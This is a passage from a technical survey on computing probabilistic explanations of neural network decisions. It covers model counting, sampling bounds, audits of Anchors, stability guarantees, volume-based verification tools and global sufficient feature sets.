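Counting also helps if only some inputs are valid. Narodytska and colleagues noted in 2019 that a sampling algorithm can measure precision very efficiently if every combination of feature values is allowed. With constraints, such as a user's preferences or a limit on the distance from x, most random inputs may be invalid and have to be discarded. A counter avoids this by taking the constraints as additional clauses.

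### Later work

Since then, few researchers seem to have used counting to search for explanations of neural networks. Narodytska and colleagues had earlier used it only to check explanations that another program had produced. Izza and colleagues planned to extend their method beyond Boolean features by combining counters with solvers that also handle arithmetic.

Two papers from 2026 take other approaches. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* explains networks whose neurons communicate by on-off pulses, trained on handwritten digits. It represents such a network as a logical model and uses the model to find exact explanations rather than probabilistic ones. It proves that every pixel in these explanations has a non-zero connection to the hidden layer. Koriche and colleagues look for probabilistic explanations, but without counting. They show that minimising the error they care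 about is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, and instead minimise a related error that is easier to compute.

Better counters have since appeared. The deletion algorithm could use the one with native rules for neurons instead of ApproxMC-PB, and the search would not need to change.

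## Estimating precision by sampling

A program can also estimate precision without a formula or a solver. It repeatedly runs the network, keeping the features in the set S at their values and drawing the others at random. The estimate is the share of runs in which the class stays the same. This works for any classifier, because the program needs only the classifier's outputs, and for any input distribution the program can sample from.

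### How many samples are enough

Let p be the true precision and p̂ the estimate after N independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large error:

Pr[ |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2·e^(−2Nε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ when

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At δ = 0.05, a tolerance of ε = 0.05 takes 738 runs and ε = 0.01 takes 18,445. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so these figures are the same for a loan application with ten entries and a photograph with a million pixels. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of runs, but increasing the confidence adds relatively few. A search with 100 tests has to divide δ among them, which at ε = 0.05 raises the runs per test from 738 to only 1,659. Izza and colleagues used this formula to explain random forests.

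### Fewer samples when failures are rare

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every value of p, including 1/2, where the results vary most. The variance of a single run is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 1/2 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account and gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) · ( 2p(1 − p)/ε² + 2/(3ε) ).

For p = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 977 runs instead of 18,445. In practice p is unknown, so a program also has to estimate the variance from the samples, which takes somewhat more runs.

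The calculation is simplest when no run changes the class. If the precision were below 1 − ε, the probability that all N runs keep the class would be less than (1 − ε)^N. This bound is at most δ when N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε), so N runs without a class change then establish a precision of at least 1 − ε with confidence 1 − δ. The table compares the sample sizes at δ = 0.05.

| ε | Hoeffding, errors in both directions | Hoeffding, overestimates only | No failure in any run |
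|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 600 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 14,979 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 1,497,867 | 2,995 |

The 299-run test, which allows no failures, often rejects sets whose precision is above 0.99. A set with a precision of 0.995 passes it only 22% of the time. A test with 1,049 runs that allows up to five failures also guarantees a precision of 0.99, and the same set passes it about 57% of the time.

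The program has to fix N and the permitted number of failures in advance. A set with a precision just below 0.99 has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test. If the program repeats the test until the set passes, it is more likely than not to wrongly accept the set within 14 attempts.

### When counting is better

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error to a fixed amount, but sampling can also limit it to a factor, as an approximate model counter does. To estimate the share of failures within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence, the usual setting of ApproxMC, a sample must contain about 15 failures on average. That takes about 1,500 runs if 1% of the matching inputs change the class, and about 15 billion if one in a billion does. The counter lists no more solutions in the second case than in the first, so the reason to use it instead of sampling is clearest when failures are very rare.

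*Input constraints* are a weaker reason. The simplest way to sample under constraints is to draw inputs freely and discard the invalid ones. Discarding an input doesn't require running the network, so this is practical unless valid inputs are extremely rare. For example, if valid inputs can differ from x in at most half of the free features, and there are ten free features with five equally likely values each, about 3% of random inputs are valid.

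For stricter constraints, a solver can generate the samples. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022) write the constraints as a Boolean formula and sample its solutions almost uniformly. Only the constraints need a formula, so the network can be of any kind. One of their examples uses a bank's marketing data, where students must be unmarried and under 35, and clients the bank has never contacted can't have an outcome from an earlier contact.

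Their tool estimates a share within a chosen factor and adjusts the number of samples as results come in. Such algorithms are fast when the share is large and very slow when it is small, so the tool first checks whether the share exceeds a threshold and stops if it doesn't. On 150 formulas that Narodytska and colleagues had used to check Anchors, the tool was on average 7.5 times as fast as ApproxMC, with the same guarantee. The presence of constraints is therefore not enough reason to choose counting over sampling.

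Counting can also produce a certificate that a verified program can check. An auditor can easily check a sampling result by rerunning the network on the same inputs. Both checks depend on a trusted source of random bits. The certificate is most useful when failures are so rare that rerunning the samples would require billions of network evaluations.

Neither method is suitable for showing that the precision is exactly 1, which is a task for a verifier. Whether it is exactly 1 can matter, because *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a rule with a precision of exactly 1 always gives some information about the classifier, however complex, provided the rule applies to a positive share of inputs.

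### How Anchors builds a rule

Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) is a widely used explanation method that estimates precision by sampling. An anchor is a rule that x satisfies and whose precision is at least T. A rule is a set of conditions, such as "married" and "works more than 45 hours a week", so it can restrict a feature to a range or a single value. Among the rules that reach T with confidence 1 − δ, the method looks for the one with the greatest *coverage*, the probability that the rule applies to a random input.

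The search adds one condition at a time:

1. Start with an empty rule.
2. Extend each current rule by every possible further condition, and drop extensions whose coverage is no greater than that of the best anchor so far.
3. Use sampling to find the ten extensions with the highest precision.
4. Sample these further until it is clear whether each one reaches T, and record the anchor with the greatest coverage.
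5. Repeat from step 2 until no extensions are left.

Drawing the same number of samples for every candidate in step 3 would waste most of them on poor rules. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each play runs the network once on a random input that satisfies the rule.

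The algorithm, KL-LUCB, maintains a lower and an upper limit on each candidate's precision. To find the single best rule, it repeatedly samples the candidate with the highest estimated precision and the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when the rival's upper limit is at most ε above the leader's lower limit. The chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ.

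Suppose the class stays the same in all 20 runs for a rule about income, but in only 12 of 20 for a rule about age. Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence for each limit, puts the income rule's precision above 0.73 and the age rule's below 0.87. These ranges overlap, so more runs are needed to tell which rule is more precise. KL-LUCB uses a sharper inequality that adapts to the variance. In a simplified form, it gives a lower limit of 0.86 for the income rule and an upper limit of 0.83 for the age rule, which separates the two. The real algorithm uses wider limits because they have to hold for all candidates throughout the sampling.

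Ribeiro and colleagues set T = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. The search uses the same δ in every round, so the probability of at least one error across the rounds can exceed 5%. Koriche and colleagues point out that the guarantee also doesn't limit the length of the rule. For one income prediction near the class boundary, the anchor needed 9 conditions for an applicant described by 12 features.

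To test the rules on real records, Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for one part of each data set and applied them to another. For a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the average precision was 95.6% on income data, 96.7% on loans and 93.4% on reoffending, the last slightly below the target. An anchor applied on average to 7.6% of the income records, 16.6% of the loan records and 1.1% of the reoffending records.

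They also asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs. After seeing one anchor for the income data, the students answered 43% of the questions and got all of those right. After one LIME explanation, they answered 89% and got 68% of those right. With a second anchor, they answered 62% and got 87% of those right.

### Checking Anchors by counting

Narodytska and colleagues used ApproxMC to check the precision that Anchors reports. For each of their binarized networks, trained on the same three data sets, they computed anchors for 300 random test inputs, with T = 0.95. The reported precision averaged about 0.99 on all three data sets. They then counted how many inputs satisfying each anchor keep the class, first among all combinations of feature values and then only among inputs that differ from x in at most half of the remaining features.

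| Data | Mean gap, all combinations | Mean gap, near the input |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult (income) | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On the income data, the precision found by counting averaged only about 0.65. Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' estimates are unrealistically high on some data sets.

Random error is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Anchors accepts a rule only when the lower limit on its precision exceeds 0.95, and a few wrong acceptances would hardly change an average over 300 inputs. The counter's errors averaged about 4% on other formulas.

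A better explanation is that the two methods measured precision under different distributions. For tabular data, Anchors takes a random record from a data set and changes only the features in the rule, so the other features keep values that occur together in real records. The count gives every combination of feature values equal weight. Suppose a network predicts a low income unless the capital gain is "high", which is true of 4% of records. A rule that leaves this feature free has a precision of 0.96 on Anchors' samples. If the feature has three categories, the same rule has a precision of 0.67 under the count, although neither method has made an error.

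### How much the distribution explains

The audit did not rerun Anchors with uniform samples on the same networks, which would have distinguished between the two possible causes. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* reports such an experiment for decision trees, where exact precision is easy to compute. The researchers ran Anchors twice on each data set, once with the training data and once with uniform samples, and measured the precision of both sets of explanations under the uniform distribution. The target precision was 95%.

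| Data | Precision with training data | Precision with uniform samples | Average length, training data | Average length, uniform samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 76.8% | 93.7% | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| dermatology | 32.9% | 87.2% | 4.8 | 13.1 |
| kr-vs-kp (chess) | 69.4% | 97.3% | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| soybean | 33.6% | 75.0% | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| letter | 71.3% | 66.3% | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| spambase | 63.3% | 65.3% | 6.3 | 28.0 |
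| texture | 32.2% | 31.6% | 16.5 | 17.5 |

Uniform samples closed nearly all of the gap to 95% precision on the income data (adult) and much of it on the next three data sets, but made little difference on the last three. Average precision over the seven data sets rose from 54% to 74%, so the choice of distribution accounts for about half of the shortfall.

The paper doesn't explain the rest. One possible cause is that the last three data sets consist of numeric measurements, which Anchors groups into ranges, while the exact calculation may hold each feature at a single value. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), which reports an earlier version of the experiment, also notes that Anchors' program can generate samples outside the distribution it receives.

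Most of the 0.34 gap on the income data probably comes from the distribution. Anchors came close to its target on these data when it sampled uniformly, and its rules also held for about 95% of real test records. This evidence is indirect because the experiments used other classifiers, and there is no similar test for the lending and recidivism data. The smaller gaps near the input also fit this explanation, because inputs that share more values with a real record are less likely to be unusual.

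The audit still matters to anyone who needs a guarantee for all combinations of values, because the precision that Anchors reports doesn't provide one.

### Stability guarantees for importance scores

Sampling can also support a guarantee for methods that score features. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, keep the highest-scoring quarter of an input's features, blank out the rest, and test whether the class stays the same when they restore some of the blanked features. The *stability rate* at radius r is the share of all sets of up to r blanked features that can be restored without changing the class. In one example, a vision network recognises a sea turtle from the parts of a photograph that LIME selects, but restoring three more parts changes the output to "coral reef".

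This rate differs from precision because each remaining feature is either blank or has its original value, never a new one. The guarantee therefore covers only partly blanked copies of x.

Jin and colleagues estimate the stability rate by randomly sampling which features to restore. With ε = δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality requires 150 samples. If all 150 leave the predicted class unchanged, the formula for samples without failures gives a stability rate of at least 98.5% with 90% confidence.

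Jin and colleagues also use samples without failures to certify *hard stability*, which means that no permitted choice of features to restore changes the class. The sampled certificate is weaker because it only limits the share of choices that change the class. An image in their tests has 196 square patches, of which 49 are kept. There are 529,544 ways to restore up to three of the other patches, and 150 samples leave nearly all of these untested. About 98% of the choices restore exactly three patches, so the overall rate also depends little on what happens when only one is restored. Jin and colleagues suggest a more cautious measure, which calculates the rate separately for each number of restored features and takes the lowest.

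The experiments covered 2,000 photographs and 10,653 short texts from Twitter. On three image classifiers, the features that LIME and SHAP selected had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods, and all the methods did better than random selection. The differences were smaller on a language model.

An earlier method, from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), guarantees hard stability, but only for a modified classifier that averages the network's outputs over copies of the input in which each feature is kept with probability λ. If the most probable class leads the next by a margin m, restoring up to m/(2λ) features cannot change the predicted class. The margin is at most 1, so with λ = 0.25 the guarantee covers at most two features. A smaller λ extends it to more features but makes the classifier less accurate.

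Sampling leaves the network unchanged and gives useful guarantees at much larger radii. Jin and colleagues caution that a statistical guarantee may not be enough in some high-stakes settings, because an adversary could still make a harmful choice of features.

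## Measuring precision when inputs are continuous

If income and debt can be any real numbers in a range, infinitely many applications match a given explanation, so precision has to be defined by volume instead of by counting. The precision of a feature set is then the fraction of the matching region's volume where the network keeps its output. Sampling can estimate this fraction in the same way as before. Most of the methods below instead divide the region into pieces, determine whether the class can change within each piece, and add up the volumes.

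### From a robustness query to a precision query

A robustness query asks whether the network keeps its class for every input in a box B around x. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, relax "every" to a proportion p. In the notation used here, their condition is

vol({z in B : f(z) = f(x)}) / vol(B) ≥ p.

To get the precision of a feature set S, let B contain only inputs that agree with x on S. Each feature in S gets an interval of width zero, and the others vary over their full range or within a radius r. A verifier searches the same region when it tests an exact explanation, but it checks whether the class ever changes there, while precision depends on the share of the region where the class changes.

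A box with a side of width zero has no volume, so the formula would give 0/0. We can avoid this by substituting the fixed values into the network, where they become constants in the first layer, and measuring volume over the free features only.

For example, a network might have three inputs between 0 and 1 and one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3), and output "refuse" when h ≤ 0.5. At x = (0.2, 0.4, 1), h is 0, so the network refuses. Fixing feature 3 at 1 gives h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), so the network refuses whenever x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5. This holds everywhere in the unit square except a corner triangle of area 1/8, so the precision of {3} is 7/8. An exact explanation also needs feature 1 or feature 2.

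A precision of 1 still means that the explanation is exact, apart from ties between classes. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously, so if a different class scores strictly higher at one input, it also does so at nearby inputs. Together, these exceptions have positive volume, which lowers the precision below 1.

### Splitting with a verifier

For a larger network, calculating the area from a formula is impractical. The network is linear on each of many small regions, and Zhang and colleagues note that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. An algorithm can instead split the box into pieces until a verifier can give a definite answer for most of them.

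In the example, cutting the unit square into quarters gives three squares where the network always refuses and one mixed square, where x1 and x2 are both above 0.5. Cutting the mixed square into quarters gives one square where the class never changes, one where it always changes, and two mixed ones. Every later cut of a mixed square gives the same result.

| Side of the smallest squares | Area that keeps the class | Area that changes it | Mixed squares | Precision lies between |
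|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.750 | 0 | 1 | 0.750 and 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.813 | 0.063 | 2 | 0.813 and 0.938 |
| 1/8 | 0.844 | 0.094 | 4 | 0.844 and 0.906 |
| 1/1,024 | 0.8748 | 0.1248 | 512 | 0.8748 and 0.8752 |

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, turn this into an exact count. They treat the inputs as a very fine grid, as they are on any computer, and define #DNN-Verification as the task of counting the grid points that violate a given property. If the property is "the class is f(x)", the share of violations is one minus the precision. For each piece, their algorithm asks a verifier two questions:

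1. Does any input in the piece violate the property? If not, the piece contributes nothing to the count.
2. Does any input in the piece satisfy it? If not, every point in the piece counts.

If both answers are yes, the algorithm halves the piece and repeats the questions for each half.

The mixed pieces lie along the boundary between the classes, so in the example, halving the side of the squares doubles the number of mixed pieces. With d free features, the boundary typically has d − 1 dimensions, so halving every side multiplies the number of mixed pieces by about 2^(d−1), which is 16 for five features and 512 for ten. Each piece also requires up to two verifier queries, each of which can take exponential time. Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete by translating a formula so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violation.

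In the experiments, the exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

### A randomised count and its rival

The same paper presents CountingProVe, a method that needs less computation. It resembles hashing-based counting but cuts the region with flat splits instead of parity constraints. It splits the box so that about half of the sampled violations fall on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats until an exact count of the remaining piece takes a fraction of a second. After s splits, it multiplies that count by 2^s and divides by a safety factor of 2^β.

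Each violation survives s random choices with probability 2^(−s), so the estimate averages 2^(−β) times the true count, however uneven the splits are. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average, one round overestimates the count with probability at most 2^(−β). The algorithm takes the lowest estimate from t rounds, which is too high only if every round overestimates. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the probability that this happens is at most 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. A second run, which counts the inputs that satisfy the property, gives the upper limit.

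Marzari and colleagues tested CountingProVe on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Under one safety property, the network must not rate "clear of conflict" highest when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. For network 2-7, CountingProVe took four hours to produce a range of 2.35% to 5.22% for the share of inputs that violate this property.

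Plain sampling does far better than splitting if only the violation rate matters. In a later experiment, the same group ran a million random inputs through this network in half a second and found violations in 2.65% of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, that figure is within 0.17 percentage points of the true rate with 99% confidence. Splitting is worth the extra computation only if it shows where the violations lie or removes the chance of error.

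### Safe pieces from sampled outputs

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, aim to locate the safe inputs. Their tool, ε-ProVe, replaces the verifier with samples:

1. Add an output that is at least 0 when the network satisfies the property and negative when it does not. For an explanation, this would be the score of the class f(x) minus the highest rival score.
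2. Draw n random inputs from a piece and record the lowest and highest value of this output.
3. If the lowest value is at least 0, store the piece as safe. If the highest is negative, store it as unsafe.
4. Otherwise split the piece and repeat, until the pieces reach a minimum size ε. Leave out any that are still undecided.

The sampled range is usually narrower than the true one, so a piece stored as safe may contain violations. Wilks's 1942 result on *tolerance limits* bounds their share. With probability 1 − Rⁿ, where n is the number of sampled inputs, at least a share R of all inputs in the piece have an output no lower than the sampled minimum. This holds for any network. For a piece that passes, the bound is the same as that from a sampling test with no failures.

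Marzari and colleagues set R = 99.5% and asked for 99.9% confidence over all the stored pieces together. For up to 10,000 pieces this takes about 3,200 samples per piece, and they drew 3,500. The guarantee reads:

*With probability at least 99.9% over the random samples, at most 0.5% of the volume of each piece stored as safe violates the property.*

A piece with 0.1% violations passes about 3% of the time. If the safe pieces fill a share V of the region, the precision is at least 0.995·V.

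The 99.9% figure is slightly too high because the proof counts only the stored pieces. Each piece that the algorithm tests and then splits was also a chance to accept a bad one. With up to 18 successive splits, there could be about 524,000 tests, and the union bound then gives 98.7%.

In one check, the researchers ran an exact counter on all 252 safe pieces of a two-input network. Only two contained any violations, and the worse of them had 0.049%, a tenth of what the guarantee allows. (The paper's supplement compares this with a limit of 0.05%, a misprint for 0.5%.)

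The theorem also guarantees *coverage*, meaning that the stored pieces fill most of the truly safe volume. If the safe set divides into boxes with sides of at least kε, the tool finds at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of that volume. The guarantee requires R > 1 − ε^d and k ≥ 3. With five inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1 and R = 99.5%, ε has to exceed 0.34. Since k is at least 3, the boxes would need sides longer than the whole range, so the guarantee cannot apply to ACAS Xu at these settings. It also doesn't apply to a safe set with a slanted boundary, like the one in the example, because no finite set of boxes can fit it exactly.

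Measured coverage was much better than expected from the theorem. The table's reference values come from the exact counter for the small networks and from a million samples for the others.

| Network | Inputs | Safe pieces | Volume found safe | Reference value | Time | Time for the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 32 | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0.4 s | 234 min |
| 2 hidden layers of 32 | 2 | 251 | 43.7% | 44.5% | 0.3 s | 196 min |
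| robot navigation, 2 hidden layers of 64 | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 61 s | 0.6 s |
| robot navigation, 2 hidden layers of 64 | 22 | 845 | 53.0% | 55.9% | 76 s | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu 2-1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 27 s | 0.6 s |

The missing volume matters when the true share is close to the threshold T. For ACAS Xu 2-1, the pieces guarantee a share of only 0.97, so a test at T = 0.98 would fail even though the true share is about 0.99.

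RF-ProVe, a successor to ε-ProVe, describes the safe region with fewer boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) present it in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. It trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 labelled inputs, takes the leaves that contain only safe inputs, and tests each leaf with fresh samples. On the hardest of their control tasks, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the safe volume with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, while ε-ProVe produced 4,929 boxes and covered 85% before it ran into memory problems. Testing with fresh samples reduced the unsafe share of the boxes' volume from 3.4% to 0.3%. However, RF-ProVe applies its 99.9% confidence to each box separately, so the union bound guarantees no more than about 86% confidence for all 136 together.

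### Bounds from both sides

If a verifier proves the status of each piece, the volumes give guaranteed lower and upper limits on the precision, as in the table for the unit square. Verifiers already use branch and bound for single queries, and it can also tighten these limits, as in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024).

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the cuts more carefully. Their algorithm always works on the undecided piece with the highest probability. It samples inputs there, keeps mostly those with outputs near the boundary, and fits a small regression tree to them. The tree's leaves become the new pieces. The samples are used only to choose where to cut, so a bad choice slows the algorithm but cannot make the limits wrong.

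The inputs follow a normal distribution instead of a uniform one. If the features are independent, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, and for correlated features the algorithm rotates the boxes. A normal distribution would suit explanations well, because fixing some features leaves the others normally distributed, with a mean and covariance given by a short formula.

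On nine ACAS Xu networks, the upper and lower limits on the probability were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points apart after 47 to 386 seconds. Simple halving did not finish on any of them within two hours. Li and colleagues had tuned their settings on the network with the narrowest gap. At a threshold of 0.95, these limits would confirm four of the nine networks and leave five undecided. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gaps ranged from 8 to 65 points, and the widest limits barely constrain the probability.

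Images have too many inputs for this kind of splitting. PREMAP and its successor, PREMAP2, can split on hidden neurons instead, as verifiers do. In each piece, linear bounds on the scores define a region where the class provably stays the same. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, which extends the method to convolutional networks.

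The parts are no longer boxes, and PREMAP2 estimates their volumes by sampling. Every input in them is certain to keep the class, but the share of the region that they fill is an estimate. Björklund and colleagues add confidence intervals from the *bootstrap*, which redraws from the existing samples many times and measures how much the estimate varies. With 2,000 samples, most of the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide. But the bootstrap is an approximation, and it fails when exceptions are rare. If no sample changes the class, the redrawn sets contain no exceptions either, and the interval shrinks to the single value 1.

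### Formulas that mix yes-or-no and continuous variables

Many tables combine yes-or-no features with continuous ones. *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (Shaw and Meel, 2025) extends hashing-based counting to formulas with both types of variable. Its tool, pact, applies the random constraints only to the discrete variables and uses a solver that also handles arithmetic. The tool's guarantee has the same form as ApproxMC's.

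The tool pact counts the discrete assignments that *at least one* choice of real values completes to a solution, so it does not measure volume. Suppose an explanation leaves ten yes-or-no features and the applicant's income free. If pact is used to count changes of class, it counts each of the 1,024 combinations of those features once if any income changes the decision, whether only a narrow band of incomes does so or every income does.

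The result still gives a lower bound on the precision. If 51 combinations allow a change, the other 973 never do, so with all combinations equally likely the precision is at least 0.95, and it may be much higher. For measuring the volume itself, Shaw and Meel point to *weighted model integration*, the related problem of adding up the volume of the real-valued solutions for each discrete assignment.

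With ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and an hour per formula, pact finished 456 of 3,119 benchmark formulas, compared with 83 for the best earlier tool. Parity constraints again worked best, while with constraints based on multiplication, pact finished at most 40 formulas. On 64 formulas with known counts, the average error was about 3% and the largest was 26%.

### Which of these tools have explained a decision

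Of these methods, only PREMAP2 has produced explanations. Researchers have used CountingProVe, ε-ProVe, RF-ProVe, the exact counter and the method of Li and colleagues only to measure robustness or safety, and Shaw and Meel did not test pact on neural networks. *Verified SHAP* (2026) also starts from verifier bounds over boxes, but it uses them to bound Shapley values, not to find a sufficient set.

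Björklund and colleagues first tested robustness to stickers and glare on traffic signs. They let the pixels in a rectangular patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels vary, held the rest of a 32 × 32 image fixed, and asked for what share of the patch's possible pixel values the network keeps its class. This share is the precision of the set of fixed pixels. Within ten minutes, PREMAP2 certified at least 90% of the class-preserving volume for 85% of the patches on a network with three layers of 300 neurons, and for 70% on a small convolutional network. A tool that splits only on input features did so for 29% and 13% of the patches, respectively. Stopping at 90% of the volume is too early for strict precision thresholds, because the certified value may be only 0.9 even when the true precision is 1.

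To explain a decision, they moved a 4 × 4 patch across the image and ranked the positions by this share. Pixels matter more where a larger share of patches changes the class. They tested the ranking on 20 images, each made of one traffic sign and three unrelated pictures, so that the relevant quarter was known. The highlighted pixels always lay in the correct quarter, but in about a fifth of the explanations PREMAP2 found no patch that could change the class, so there was nothing to rank. Using the time needed for certification as a second criterion brought the results close to those of SHAP, which took a few seconds at most.

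The result is an importance map in which each score has a definite meaning, rather than a small set of pixels that determines the class. Finding such a set would require PREMAP2 to solve much harder problems, because an explanation of ten pixels leaves the other 1,014 of the 1,024 pixels free to vary, while the largest patch frees only 36.

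## Other forms of explanation that are easier to compute

The methods so far look for a small feature set that explains one decision of a given network. The task can become much easier if a method instead explains all the network's decisions together, describes one decision by a short weighted sum, accepts that some inputs get a bad explanation, or trains the network to choose its own feature sets.

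### One feature set for the whole network

A *global* sufficient reason is a feature set chosen for the network as a whole. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues judge such a set by its precision averaged over all inputs:

v(S) = average over x of Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ], with x and z drawn from D.

The average precision v(S) is the probability that the network assigns the same class to a random input and to a second input drawn at random from those with the same values on S. If income and debt have an average precision of 0.95, two random applicants with the same income and debt get the same decision 95% of the time.

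The table compares the two measures for the neuron from the first section, with all eight inputs equally likely.

| Features held fixed | Precision at (1,1,1) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 17/32 |
| {1} | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| {2} | 1/4 | 9/16 |
| {3} | 3/4 | 13/16 |
| {1,2} | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 7/8 |
| {2,3} | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 |

Adding feature 2 to {3} lowers the precision at (1,1,1) from 3/4 to 1/2, but it raises the precision at the other three inputs with x3 = 1, so the average precision rises. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers this average. The result holds for any distribution, any number of classes, and both discrete and continuous features.

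The proof is short for two classes and Boolean features. Fix the values of the features in S, and let p be the share of matching inputs in class 1. Two random matching inputs are in the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². Adding a feature splits the matching inputs into two groups, which make up shares P1 and P0 of them and have class-1 shares g1 and g0. The old share p is the weighted average of g1 and g0, and an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. The probability of agreement therefore rises by

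2 · P1 · P0 · (g1 − g0)²,

which cannot be negative. For the neuron with x3 = 1, feature 2 splits the inputs into groups with class-1 shares of 1 and 1/2, so the gain is 1/8. With x3 = 0 the output is always 0 and there is no gain. The average gain is 1/16, which takes {3} from 13/16 to 7/8.

### Deletion works again

Since adding a feature never lowers the average, a set is subset-minimal if no single feature can be removed, just as with exact explanations. The algorithm starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the highest average, stopping when any further removal would take the average below T. The stopping test in the published pseudocode uses "min", but it should use "max" for the proof to hold. For the neuron at T = 0.85, the algorithm removes feature 1 or feature 2 and then stops.

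On a data set, the algorithm runs the network once per record and then compares records that agree on S. With 10,000 records, it compares at most 50 million pairs for each set it tests, however large the network is. For a decision tree with independent features, the algorithm can compute the average exactly by going through all pairs of leaves.

For decision trees under the uniform distribution, finding a subset-minimal set takes polynomial time for the average but is NP-hard for a single decision if the user supplies T.

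For neural networks, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal explanation of a single decision is hard even if the data set has one record. They take an input of all ones, a record of all zeros, and a network that outputs 1 if a given formula is true or if every feature is 1. To test a set S of features, they keep those features at 1 and take the rest from the record. A set that leaves out any feature preserves the output only if the mixed input satisfies the formula, so an algorithm that finds subset-minimal sets would solve SAT.

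This comparison is less direct than the one for trees, because the hardness proof combines features from two inputs into a new one, while the polynomial-time algorithm only compares records that agree on S. With combined inputs, even the average can fall. Suppose the records are (0,0) and (1,1) and the network outputs 1 when the two features differ. With no features fixed, the average is 1. Fixing feature 1 and taking feature 2 from a random record lowers it to 1/2.

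### How close to the smallest set

At T = 1 there is exactly one subset-minimal global set, which contains every feature that ever affects the output, and that may well be all of them. At lower thresholds there can be a huge number of subset-minimal sets. For example, in a majority vote among 21 yes-or-no features, all 352,716 sets of 11 features are subset-minimal for a suitable T.

If the features are independent, the average is also *supermodular*, meaning that adding a feature to a set raises the average at least as much as adding it to any subset of that set. Adding feature 1 of the neuron raises the average by 1/32 for the empty set, 1/16 for {2} or {3}, and 1/8 for {2,3}. This property can fail when features are dependent. If the output equals x1 and x2 tends to match x1, then feature 2 is informative on its own but adds nothing once feature 1 is fixed.

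Bassan and colleagues use supermodularity to analyse a second algorithm, which starts with no features and keeps adding the one that raises the average most. They state that its result is larger than the smallest set by a factor of at most a constant times

1/(1 − κ) + ln( v(all features) / lowest v of any single feature ).

The curvature κ compares what a feature adds when it comes last with what it adds when it comes first. The bound based on it is unreliable when features matter mainly in combination. For example, suppose a network with seven features outputs 1 if exactly one of features 1 and 2 is 1, or if features 3 to 7 are all 1. Under the uniform distribution, {1,2} has an average precision of 0.97, so it is enough at T = 0.95. But neither feature raises the average without the other, so the algorithm adds the other five first and ends with all seven. The difference in size between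 the algorithm's set and {1,2} grows without limit as the list of other features gets longer.

The paper defines κ as one minus the lowest ratio of a feature's last gain to its first. For a supermodular average that ratio is at least 1, so the first term can't exceed 1, and the example contradicts the bound. If the ratio is inverted, the first term is infinite in this example, so the bound guarantees nothing. The deletion algorithm does find {1,2} in this example.

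The guarantee is better for *contrastive* sets, which contain features that, when redrawn at random, change the class with at least a chosen probability. Averaged over inputs, this probability is 1 minus the average precision of the remaining features, so each added feature raises it by less as the set grows. The addition algorithm therefore gets within a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of records. For a single decision, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP. Both approximation results for averages assume that the features are independent in the data set, which is rarely true of real records.

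### What an average leaves out

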